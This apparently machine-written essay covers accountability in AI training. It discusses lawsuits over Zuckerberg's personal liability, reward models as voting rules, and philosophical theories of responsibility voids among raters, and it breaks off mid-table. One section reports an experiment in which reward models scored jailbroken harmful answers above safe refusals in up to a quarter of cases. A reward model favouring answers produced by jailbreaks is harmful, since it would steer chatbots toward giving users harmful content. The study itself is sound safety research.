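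Reuters identified the standards' approvers by department and, in one case, by job title. Apart from Zuckerberg, the senior staff named in the filing had objected in writing. Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not comment when journalists contacted them. Unlike the former nurse's vote on the blood-pressure tablets, their dissent remained in the company's records, but the public learned of it only because a state sued.

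### When an officer is personally liable

Under US law, a company's officers are liable for its torts (civil wrongs for which victims can sue) if they took part in them or specifically directed them, but not merely because they hold office. A group of lawsuits over social media tested whether Zuckerberg was liable under this rule.

In 25 of these cases, the plaintiffs sued Mark Zuckerberg personally as well as Meta, alleging that he had helped conceal how Facebook and Instagram could harm children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims against him in April 2024. One reason, the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability for Social Media "Addiction"*, was that in several states Zuckerberg was liable for staying silent only if he had a duty to speak, and he owed none to people with whom he had no personal dealings. She let the plaintiffs try again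 by arguing that he had participated in Meta's wrongdoing as an officer.

Zuckerberg's lawyers replied in *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Personal Injury Plaintiffs' Corporate-Officer Liability Claims* (Hester, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) that an officer is liable for misfeasance (doing something wrongly) but not nonfeasance (failing to do what he should). They contrasted him with Fiat's chief executive, against whom a court let claims proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged in detail that he personally took part in hiding devices for cheating on emissions tests.

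At a hearing in July, the judge said that many chief executives are hands-off, but "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them" (Atkins, 2024, *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*). But in November she dismissed the claims again. The table is based on the account of her reasoning in *FTC Take Note* (2024) by ZwillGen, a law firm critical of attempts to hold executives personally liable.

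| What the plaintiffs alleged about Zuckerberg | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| He controlled Meta and the design of its products | If control were enough, there would be no distinction between a chief executive and the company |
| He knew about the risks and rejected safety measures, including a ban on filters that imitate plastic surgery | Rejecting a proposal is not the same as ordering staff to hide information |
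| He made misleading public statements about safety | The statements did not show that he had told anyone to conceal anything |

Products Liability Law Reporter's *Court dismisses several direct claims against Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) notes that an order to an employee to suppress a report that Meta was about to disclose would have been different. The judge, who had not heard the evidence, decided only that the allegations were too general to support the claims. She wrote that further disclosure of documents "may reveal a more active participation", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*.

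The result depended heavily on which wrong the plaintiffs alleged. They accused Zuckerberg of concealment, but his decision to allow the filters concerned the product. If they had claimed that offering the filters was itself a tort, the same decision would have looked much more like participation. Similarly, if a court found it wrongful to let a chatbot have romantic conversations with minors, proof that an executive ordered it could count for more than proof that he controlled the company. The same rule may matter in claims against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

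It could also expose the people who approved the standards to liability. Hester and colleagues present the law of the 13 states involved as fairly uniform, but the cases they list include a Texas decision that holds an officer liable if he "had knowledge of and assented to" the wrong. A signature is good evidence of assent, so a senior lawyer or engineer who signed the standards might be easier to sue than a chief executive who had never opened them.

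### Should knowledge and power be enough?

Defenders of the limit can argue that without it, executives would avoid learning about risks. An appeals court warned in 1985, in a passage Hester and colleagues quote, that officers would otherwise have to maintain "an almost total ignorance" of their company's products to be safe from lawsuits. An executive who could be sued over any warning she had read would have a reason not to read them, and her staff might stop writing them. Children would be worse off if the head of child safety kept his objections to himself. The company also remains liable, and it can pay far more than any individual.

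But the limit creates a similar temptation for executives to stay out of the details. A chief executive can demand looser rules, turn down requests for safety funding and leave the exact wording to others. The less he is involved in the wording, the harder it is to show that he directed it. Thompson would ask who had the knowledge and power to correct a defective process, but under the strict reading that Zuckerberg's lawyers defend, someone who had both and did nothing is not liable. Damages from the company don't solve this problem, because shareholders bear them and the chief executive remains free to run the next product in the same way.

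Another American rule deals with both temptations better. When the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sues an individual over deceptive practices, it has to show that the person either participated in them directly or had authority to control them. It must also show that the person knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth or deliberately avoided it. ZwillGen calls this "a very similar standard" to the one in Zuckerberg's case, but the difference is large for a chief executive. Delegating a decision offers less protection because authority can take the place of participation, and choosing not to know offers none because deliberately avoiding the truth meets the knowledge test. Holding the office is still not enough for liability, so an executive who was honestly and reasonably unaware of a deception is safe. One who reads a warning and tries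 to act on it could still be at risk, so the rule would work better with a defence for people who responded reasonably to what they learned.

Canadian courts might also have treated the claims against Zuckerberg differently. In *Not in Canada You Say*, written for the British Columbia Law Institute, Blue (2025) describes two conflicting lines of Canadian cases on whether officers can be held liable when they act in good faith for the company. A Canadian judge dismisses a claim at this early stage only if it plainly has no reasonable prospect of success, so Blue thinks there would have been a fairly good chance of a different result. The plaintiffs would still have had to prove at trial what Zuckerberg had decided.

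## Reward models as voting rules: how pooling ratings picks a winner

Engineers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons set a rule for settling disagreements among raters. Unlike the people who approved Meta's standards, who knew they were setting rules, these engineers may think of their work as ordinary statistics. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, have shown that the engineers are in effect choosing a voting system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should make this choice deliberately and learn from the field's known mistakes.

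### From pooled comparisons to a Borda count

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Engineers don't know the scores in advance, so they look for the ones that best match the comparisons they have. If p(a, b) is the share of raters who preferred a to b, they minimise

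L(r) = −Σ [p(a, b) log P(a beats b) + p(b, a) log P(b beats a)] + (λ/2) Σ r(a)².

The first sum runs over all pairs of answers and penalises predictions that differ from the recorded shares. The second stops the scores from growing without limit when raters are unanimous. Like InstructGPT's version, the formula omits who the raters were and why they disagreed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as her income, her values or the question she was answering. They proved that when raters differ in these ways, the standard method ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

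*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, ignoring the λ term, an answer with more wins must get a higher score. At the lowest point of the loss, the wins the model predicts for each answer must add up to the answer's actual wins, and raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in 1929 while working on tournaments.

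The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Developers have only a few comparisons for each prompt, and their reward models score all answers with the same parameters. Their rankings may therefore differ from the Borda ranking.

### Two winners from the same 100 raters

Suppose a developer collects three new answers to the question about blood-pressure tablets. Answer A says many people manage without the tablets. Answer B tells the user, in one sentence, to ask her doctor first. Answer C gives the same advice in three paragraphs of warnings. Of 100 raters, 55 want a short, reassuring answer and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 put safety first and rank them B, C, A. Every rater judges every pair.

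| Pair | Raters' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 37 to 63 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 | 73 to 27 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |

B wins 145 comparisons, A wins 110 and C wins 45, so B gets the highest score. The last column shows what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts after fitting, with λ close to zero. It gives B a 63% chance of beating A, although most raters preferred A. B's unanimous win over C raised its score, and because each answer has only one score, this also raises B's predicted chance of beating A.

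Now suppose the developer first reduces each pair of answers to the label most raters chose. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, and report that many prominent projects reduce their data this way. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater each, so they could not be reduced to a majority label.

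If the developer never samples C, A beats B by 55 to 45 under either rule. Under the formula Halpern and colleagues use, B wins only if C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers. An engineer who adjusts a setting to get more varied answers could therefore change the winner without knowing it.

No rater changed her mind in any of these cases. Whatever responsibility the raters have for the result, the people who set the rule and sampled the answers determined whether the user would hear that she could manage without her tablets.

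Either winner is defensible. A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other answers, but 45 raters rank it last. Everyone ranks B first or second. Borda's rule tends to favour such widely acceptable answers, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness. For a medical question, a developer might reasonably ask a pharmacist instead of using either rule.

Near-duplicates make the result even more dependent on sampling. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, with 52% in favour of the Chinese one. If someone lists its two floors as separate options, its votes split and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. People in this example vote only for their first choice, but such "clones" also badly affect Borda's rule, and language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives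 less weight to answers with many neighbours, but someone must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours.

Pooling can also reward dishonesty. If 36 of A's 55 supporters falsely ranked B last, B's total would fall to 109, and A would win with 110. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that earlier methods for combining diverse preferences assumed truthful feedback. Paid raters have little reason to coordinate such a vote, but users with strong political views might have more.

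Neither rule accounts for how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the poorest 20% and −1 point to everyone else. On average it's worth 1.2 points, but it loses the vote 80 to 20. They proved that no method can reliably recover such averages from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

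### Mixing two questions in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context using the hh-rlhf dataset, in which Anthropic's crowdworkers judged helpfulness in half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other half. A single reward model trained on both halves has no information about which question the workers were answering.

The researchers then collected pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it agreed with the workers about which of two ordinary replies was more helpful.

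| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, normal distribution, cautious | Both halves | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Range of scores, fixed categories, cautious | Both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

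The standard model trained on both halves favoured the harmful answer in a quarter of cases, probably because a jailbroken answer is often more "helpful" than a refusal. The last two models predict a range of scores for each answer. The researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer that was helpful by one standard and harmful by the other scored low. In the better of these two models, this nearly halved the failures and reduced agreement about helpfulness by only two percentage points.

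When the researchers used the same two models without this caution, the failure rates were 30.5% and 32.1%, worse than the standard model's. The improvement therefore depended on a decision to treat disagreement as a warning, since predicting a range was not enough by itself.

The ranges also helped detect the problem. With the first type of range, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpful half and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could tell from such a drop that raters had applied different standards, even without knowing who they were.

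The experiment tested reward models, so it doesn't show how often a finished chatbot would give harmful answers. It also mixed two questions rather than two groups of people, which may have a different effect. But the information missing from the merged data was already on file, because Anthropic had asked the two questions separately, so an engineer who merges such data can't claim that nobody could have seen the difference.

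### When every rater agrees and the model does not

Social choice theorists compare voting rules by axioms, conditions that a good rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the rule produces that ranking. Borda's rule meets the first condition but not the second. In the tablets example, the majority's ranking is A, B, C, and the Borda ranking is B, A, C.

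Ge and colleagues studied a simplified reward model that scores each answer by adding up a fixed list of features with adjustable weights. They proved that every method in a broad family, including Bradley–Terry, can fail both conditions in this setting. In their example, raters rank three answers and a near-copy of each. All the raters prefer one near-copy, c′, to its original, c, but the best-fitting weights give c the higher score. This happens because the same weights have to fit every comparison, and the tiny difference between c and c′ affects the fit much less than the larger differences between other answers.

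Using majority labels fixes the second failure but not the first, because no rule that uses only majority labels can guarantee Pareto optimality in this setting. Ge and colleagues designed a rule limited to rankings that the model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. The ranking is filled from the top, each place going to the available answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes. This rule meets both conditions, but the developer must know, at least approximately, which answer the majority prefers in each pair and where the raters are unanimous. Learning this takes far more than one judgment per pair.

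The researchers stress that their results are theoretical. They built an example to show that the failure is possible, but didn't measure how often it happens. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward models.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats both conditions as obviously desirable, but the case for respecting unanimity is much stronger. In the tablets example, pairwise majority consistency would require the developer to put A first, and the 45 raters who ranked A last have little reason to find that obviously desirable.

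### What the alternatives buy and cost

Researchers have proposed several other ways to deal with disagreement. The table applies four of them to the tablets example. The maximin result assumes that each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third.

| Method | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Trains a reward model for each group, then chooses the answer that is best for the worst-off group | B |
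| Nash learning | Chooses the answer, or mixture of answers, that no alternative beats on average | A |
| Proportional | Gives each answer roughly as often as people rank it first | A 55% of the time, B 45% |
| Group-specific models | Gives users the answer their own group prefers | A for some users, B for others |

Maximin protects minorities that the majority would outvote in a pooled model. But according to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the best-known version brings a minority close to parity with the majority only once the minority's share reaches about 20%. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models takes a lot of computing power and that balancing their competing objectives makes training unstable. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group, and whether two points on one group's scale are worth as much as two points on another's.

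Nash learning from human feedback compares whole models by how often raters prefer one model's answers to another's, so it can handle cases in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares it with RLHF by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could provide to the average benefit the trained model provides. When raters' choices follow their preferences closely, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning. Once developers add the usual penalty for departing from the original model, RLHF's distortion can be far higher, depending on how they sample the pairs of answers that raters compare.

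A method can have a terrible worst case and still work well on ordinary data. Some researchers defend RLHF by this standard. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a conference paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, both RLHF and Nash learning can end up always giving the first. The paper's proportional method starts with the share of raters who prefer each answer to its strongest rival, because no larger share could have ranked that answer first. In the tablets example, these limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and zero for C, and the model gives the answers in those proportions.

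Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Films recommended by standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but standard RLHF never recommended at least one film that some people ranked first. The most proportional version of the method won only 60% of the time, but it recommended every film at least 49% as often as exact proportionality would. They also proved that no rule can both guarantee a fixed degree of proportionality and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote, so a developer has to choose between the two.

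Proportionality suits films better than medicine. If 55% of raters prefer the answer that many people manage without the tablets, a proportional rule would give that answer to 55% of users, even though it may be wrong.

Separate models for groups or individual users avoid forcing one answer on everyone, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce what users already believe and narrow the information they see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cautions that such methods change who votes in each election but leave open how to combine the votes, since members of a group still disagree. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) addresses this by combining personal reward models with an explicit voting rule.

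Conitzer and colleagues propose making the vote a separate step in ordinary training. A small jury would rank the answers to each prompt, a published rule would merge the rankings, and engineers would train the reward model on the result. This would require several judgments per prompt, where many projects now pay for one, but anyone could see the rule, and the developer could replace it without changing the rest of the training.

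Developers can also improve on this by asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one. If half the raters choose each answer, a single comparison per person can't show whether they are all indifferent or split into two camps with strong feelings. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the difference, under certain assumptions. The developer has to record which choices came from the same person, and many datasets lack that information.

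Few of these methods have been used for long. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some are known mainly from preprints and are not yet settled practice. A developer could therefore reasonably stay with RLHF, provided it knew what it was giving up.

### Arrow's theorem as an excuse

A developer may reply that it can't be blamed for the defects of its voting rule, because every voting rule has defects. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved something close to the premise that every rule has defects. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options must not depend on how people rank a third. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, satisfies these conditions.

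Borda's rule violates the last one, because whether A or B wins in the tablets example depends on whether C is included. Majority votes on each pair avoid this problem but can produce a cycle, as in an example with 23 voters from Conitzer and colleagues.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
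| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules can pick three different winners from the same rankings. Suppose majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Under Borda's rule, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. The ranked pairs rule ignores the narrowest majority, A's victory over B, so B wins.

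The example shows that the developer had at least three alternatives, so the lack of a perfect rule doesn't excuse its choice. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that engineers can get different voting rules by changing the loss function, so the choice is also available within ordinary training. The developer should explain why it chose its rule, just as a doctor is expected to explain why she prescribed a patient a particular medicine even though every medicine has side effects.

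Arrow's theorem also doesn't explain every defect. A developer can avoid ranking an answer below one that every rater liked less, because Ge and colleagues found a rule that prevents this in the same setting where the standard method fails. The theorem doesn't determine which answers are sampled. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so a developer that asks how strongly people feel has options the theorem doesn't cover.

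Some engineers could plead ignorance instead. A team that used the standard formula in 2022 may have thought it was estimating one set of shared preferences with some noise. That excuse is weaker now that Siththaranjan and colleagues have published their 2023 result, at least for companies that employ specialists in this kind of training.

The more an aggregation rule affects the outcome, the more justification a developer owes for choosing it. To measure the effect, the developer could apply two or three rules to the same judgments and count the prompts on which the winner changes. If the winner changes on only a handful of prompts, all about tone, a short note would be enough. If it often changes on medical or political questions, the developer should be able to explain why its rule had to override the preferences of the people who lost.

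### What a developer would have to record

The tablets example adds the sampling of answers to the decisions about raters that Coyne discusses. For an outsider to review the result, the developer would have to record:

- how it produced the candidate answers, including the model, its settings and any answers it filtered out or merged as duplicates
- which pairs raters saw, how often they saw each one, and the exact instructions they had at the time
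- every judgment as the rater gave it, with ties, strength of preference and notes, under an anonymous number for each rater
- how it recruited the raters, and any information about groups that its method relies on
- which raters or judgments it removed, and why
- whether it pooled the judgments or used majority labels, how it weighted them, which loss function it used, and how it combined the resulting score with any other rewards
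- which other rules it tried, and on which prompts the winner changed
- who chose the rule, who approved it, when, and for what reasons.

Conitzer and colleagues worry that someone with the power to correct raters' errors could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. An outsider couldn't detect this without the original judgments.

Developers already keep some of these records. Huang and colleagues published the data for Collective Constitutional AI, so anyone can work out which statements the constitution would have included under simple majority rule. A commercial developer that can't publish everything could publish its rule and the reasons for it, and show the full records to an auditor.

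The reasons for choosing a rule are the easiest part of the record to leave out, since training works without them. If nobody writes them down at the time, a reviewer could recalculate every winner and still not know whom to ask about the choice.

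## Decisions that no single voter made: the theory of responsibility voids

A rule for combining judgments can approve an answer that every rater would reject. Suppose an answer passes a rubric only if it is accurate, safe and clear. Three raters, Ana, Boris and Chloe, check a new answer to the question about blood-pressure tablets.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Clear? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
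| Ana | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boris | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three raters would reject the answer for a different fault, so every criterion passes by two votes to one. A developer that counts votes criterion by criterion will approve the answer. If the model learns from it and later harms a patient, all three raters can truthfully say they thought the answer should fail.

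Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It is closely related to a puzzle that legal theorists had already noticed in courts with several judges.

### Blaming the group

The philosopher Philip Pettit used a similar case in his 2007 paper *Responsibility Incorporated*. A committee in an employee-owned firm has to decide whether the workers should give up some pay to buy a safety device. It votes separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the workers can bear the loss. All three members oppose the pay cut, each for a different reason, but the committee approves it. Pettit imagines the spouses of the poorer workers looking for someone to blame. He argues that they can blame only the group, because each member opposed the pay cut and may not have been able to foresee the effect of the procedure.

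Pettit considers an agent fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and has enough control to act on its judgment. He thinks an organised group can meet these conditions, and he and Christian List defended this view in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. He also warns that if nobody could hold groups responsible, people could organise themselves so that no one ever answered for the harm they did together. That is a good reason to hold groups responsible, but it doesn't show that the members are innocent.

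### Could the voters have done otherwise?

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that Pettit's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her action was a cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

An action counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. Ana's vote meets this test because the answer needed two yes votes on safety, and she and Chloe cast them.

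To decide whether Ana could have done otherwise, Braham and van Hees compare the "avoidance potential" of the votes open to her. This is the probability, given what she expects of the others, that her vote will not be a cause of the outcome:

ρ(A, s) = Σ p(t).

Here A is the outcome, s is her vote, and p(t) is the probability she gives to a combination t of the other votes. The sum covers every combination in which s would not be a cause of A. Suppose Ana thinks each colleague is equally likely to say yes or no on each criterion, so there are 64 equally likely combinations. If she votes honestly, she helps to cause approval in eight of them, so her avoidance potential is 87.5%. If she votes no on everything, it is 100%, because any approval would then be due to Boris and Chloe alone. Boris and Chloe could each have reached 100% in the same way.

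Ana is responsible only if that option was "eligible", meaning that others could reasonably expect her to take it. All three raters are responsible if voters may misstate their opinions, but if they may not, none of them is, and Pettit is right. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees argued that people often vote strategically anyway, so such voids matter little in practice. In the 2009 draft they were more hesitant about questions of fact, especially when committee members serve as experts.

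Raters are usually in that position. A developer asks them whether an answer is accurate because it wants to know, and a rater who called an accurate answer inaccurate to get it rejected would be falsifying data. Pettit's void is therefore more likely among raters than in an ordinary committee, by Braham and van Hees's own conditions.

Braham and van Hees mention another reply, from the philosopher Frank Hindriks, that it is always acceptable to state the truth, whatever the voter believes. If the answer was unsafe, Ana and Chloe could have said so, and others can blame them for their mistake. But blaming them seems fair only if they could have known better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a dispute about whether blame requires actual awareness of what makes an act wrong or only the capacity for that awareness. A rater with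 no medical training and 38 seconds for each answer probably lacks that capacity, unlike a pharmacist who overlooks a dangerous dose.

### A void that survives strategic voting

In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) ask whether voids can occur even if voters may say whatever they like. They assume that everyone knows the rule and that nobody has any idea how the others will vote.

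On their account, a voter is responsible for a group's decision if she could have cast a vote that was better at preventing it. One vote is better than another if it prevents the decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one more. A responsibility void occurs when a group makes a decision and no voter could have cast a better vote against it.

Under this test, there is no responsibility void in the case of Ana, Boris and Chloe. A rater's best way to prevent approval is to vote no on everything, and an answer can pass only if at least two raters vote yes on something. Those raters could have cast a better vote, so they are responsible.

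Duijf and Van De Putte's example of a void concerns farm policy, but a rubric can have the same structure. Suppose an answer passes only if it has no factual errors and contains a warning exactly when the question calls for one. All three raters find no errors, see a warning and think the question didn't call for it. The answer therefore fails, but the warning later turns out to have been vital.

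A rater who wanted to save the answer could have lied by denying that it contained a warning, or by claiming that the question called for one. Each lie could have backfired:

- If one colleague saw a necessary warning and the other thought a necessary warning was missing, denying the warning would have sunk an answer that her honest vote would have saved.
- If one colleague thought there was no warning and no need for one, and the other thought a necessary warning was missing, claiming that the question called for one would have done the same.

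Neither lie was better than the honest vote in every case, so by this test nobody is responsible for the rejection.

Duijf and Van De Putte prove that such voids can't arise if each criterion always counts in the same direction. Accuracy, safety and clarity always count in an answer's favour, but a warning counts for or against it depending on what the user asked. A guideline writer could remove the problem by replacing the two questions with a single question about whether the answer gives a warning if, and only if, the user needs one.

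The void also depends on the raters' complete uncertainty about each other. Raters who had worked from the same guidelines for months could probably guess which lie was more likely to work. All three also misjudged what the user needed, and they may be at fault for that mistake even if they are not responsible for the rejection under the test.

### Responsibility in fragments

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) proves that when there are at least three possible outcomes, any procedure without a dictator must allow either responsibility voids or fragmented responsibility. A dictator is someone who can force any outcome, whatever the others do. Braham and van Hees call a procedure complete if it rules out voids, so that however people vote, someone is responsible for every feature of the outcome. They call it uniform if it rules out fragmentation, so that everyone who is responsible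 for any feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features.

The three answers about blood-pressure tablets from the discussion of voting rules illustrate fragmentation. Answer A briefly reassures the user, B briefly sends her to her doctor, and C also sends her to her doctor but takes three paragraphs. Each rater picks one answer. Ana leads the team, so her choice wins if all three differ. She picks B, Boris picks A and Chloe picks C, so B wins. Suppose Boris and Chloe had no reason to expect one answer to get more votes than another.

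| | Choice | Responsible for the answer being short? | Responsible for sending the user to her doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | B | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | A | Yes | No |
| Chloe | C | No | Yes |

Boris's vote helped to defeat C, the only long answer, and he could have voted for it. But by voting for A he did all he could to stop the model from sending the user to her doctor. If the user comes to harm because a one-sentence answer left out something important, Ana and Boris are responsible for its brevity and Chloe is not, which seems fair.

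The proof assumes that the procedure is both complete and uniform. Completeness means that someone is responsible for each feature of the outcome. Uniformity means that everyone who is responsible is responsible for the same features, so each of them is responsible for the whole outcome. A person who has done all she can to get A has also done all she can to avoid the feature "not A". If B wins, she can't be responsible for that feature, so by uniformity she isn't responsible for anything. If people push for different answers, one of those answers must therefore win, because otherwise nobody would be responsible.

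Braham and van Hees use this to show that if a group gets its answer while everyone else pushes for other answers, the group can get that answer however the others vote. They then take the smallest group that can impose an answer and let one member push for a different one. By comparing the possible results, they show that this member could have imposed any answer alone, which makes her a dictator. For the proof, they assume that doing the most for an outcome always means doing the most to avoid its opposite, and concede that it may be hard to establish exactly when this holds.

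The theorem shows that without a dictator, some combination of votes will produce a void or fragmented responsibility, but other combinations may not. Suppose a team of three can release an answer unchanged only if all members agree, and any member can insist on adding a warning or blocking the answer. If all three choose release, each expecting the others to do so, each is responsible for every feature of the result.

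Braham and van Hees prefer fragments to voids and dictators, but they see disadvantages in them. Outsiders have to argue about which features matter most, and people who had an equal say can end up with unequal responsibility. Voters can also be responsible for results they abhor. On this account, Floridians who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have made it less likely by voting for Al Gore. A rater who honestly backs an unpopular answer may be in the same position.

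### The dean and her committee

This theorem doesn't apply to a choice between approving and rejecting, because such a choice has only two outcomes. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study these choices with a stricter test, under which a person is responsible only if, at some point in the process, she could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.

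They observe that university administrators often leave unpopular decisions to committees. In their example, a dean can approve or refuse a proposal herself, or hand it to three staff members who vote by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result alone, so none is responsible. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided the opposite herself.

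Naumov and Tao call a procedure an elected dictatorship if, however it unfolds, there is a point at which one person could guarantee whichever outcome they chose, yes or no. That person doesn't have to be the same every time. They prove that a procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. By this test, a leader who delegates a decision she could have made herself remains responsible for it.

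The proof holds only if everyone knows what has happened so far. If Bob draws the shorter of two straws, he could have avoided it by drawing the other, but it would be unfair to blame him when he couldn't tell them apart. Naumov and Tao therefore add that a person is responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome. With that condition, or with a third option such as "maybe", gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships are no longer exactly the same. An executive who could overrule any label but can't tell which of a million are wrong is more like Bob than the dean.

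*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines the opposite problem, in which several people share responsibility for the same outcome. When people decide one after another, only an elected dictatorship avoids this. A majority vote by paper ballot also avoids it, but that is because nobody is responsible under Naumov and Tao's test.

The accounts disagree about Ana, Boris and Chloe mainly because they set different standards for what a voter could have done.

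| Account | When a voter is responsible | Who is responsible for approving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | She supported the decision or could have foreseen the procedure's effect | Only the group |
| Braham and van Hees | Her vote was a cause, and an acceptable alternative was less likely to be one | All three if they may vote insincerely, otherwise none |
| Duijf and Van De Putte | She had a better vote against the decision | All three |
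| Naumov and Tao | She could have guaranteed the opposite | None of the three |

Naumov and Tao's standard is too demanding to be the only test of blame. Under majority rule, it clears every member of a committee that unanimously approves something terrible, because no single vote could have changed the result. The standard is more useful for finding people who could have settled a matter alone.

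### Raters are not a committee

These theories mostly describe people who know how their votes will count, but raters may see the criteria without learning how the developer combines their votes on them. Ana could reasonably assume that a single no vote is enough to reject an answer. She would then believe that her vote on accuracy had already blocked it and see no reason to vote no on the other criteria.

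Braham and van Hees call the result an epistemic void, in which everyone has a false but justified belief and so nobody sees that another vote would have been safer. They thought the conditions for this were too unusual to worry about in committees, but accepted that this argument is weaker in other settings. In a rating project the conditions could be ordinary, because a developer can create them by not explaining its rule.

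Raters can't see each other's votes, but neither can committee members in a secret ballot. The more important difference is that committee members can usually talk before or after they vote. If Ana, Boris and Chloe talked for even a minute, they would discover that they all wanted to reject the answer. In a rating project, the engineers who hold the data are the people most likely to discover this. They could also ask each rater for an overall verdict and flag every answer where those verdicts conflict with the count by criterion.

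Raters also haven't agreed to decide anything together. The workers in Pettit's example own a firm and have a procedure for running it. Three raters given the same task by a vendor have no common plan, have no way to reconsider the result, and may not know the others exist, so it would make little sense to hold them responsible as a group. The developer is a much better candidate, since it can compare options, change its rules and compensate people it has harmed. Applied to rating, Pettit's argument therefore supports blaming the developer, but it leaves open who inside the developer should answer.

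### Responsibility for choosing the rule

One reply to this problem is that even when no voter is responsible for a decision, whoever chose the voting rule is. That choice can make a large difference. Suppose each rater judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The developer can count votes on each criterion, or ask each rater for an overall verdict and follow the majority.

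| | Approved when counting by criterion | Approved when counting overall verdicts |
|---|---|---|
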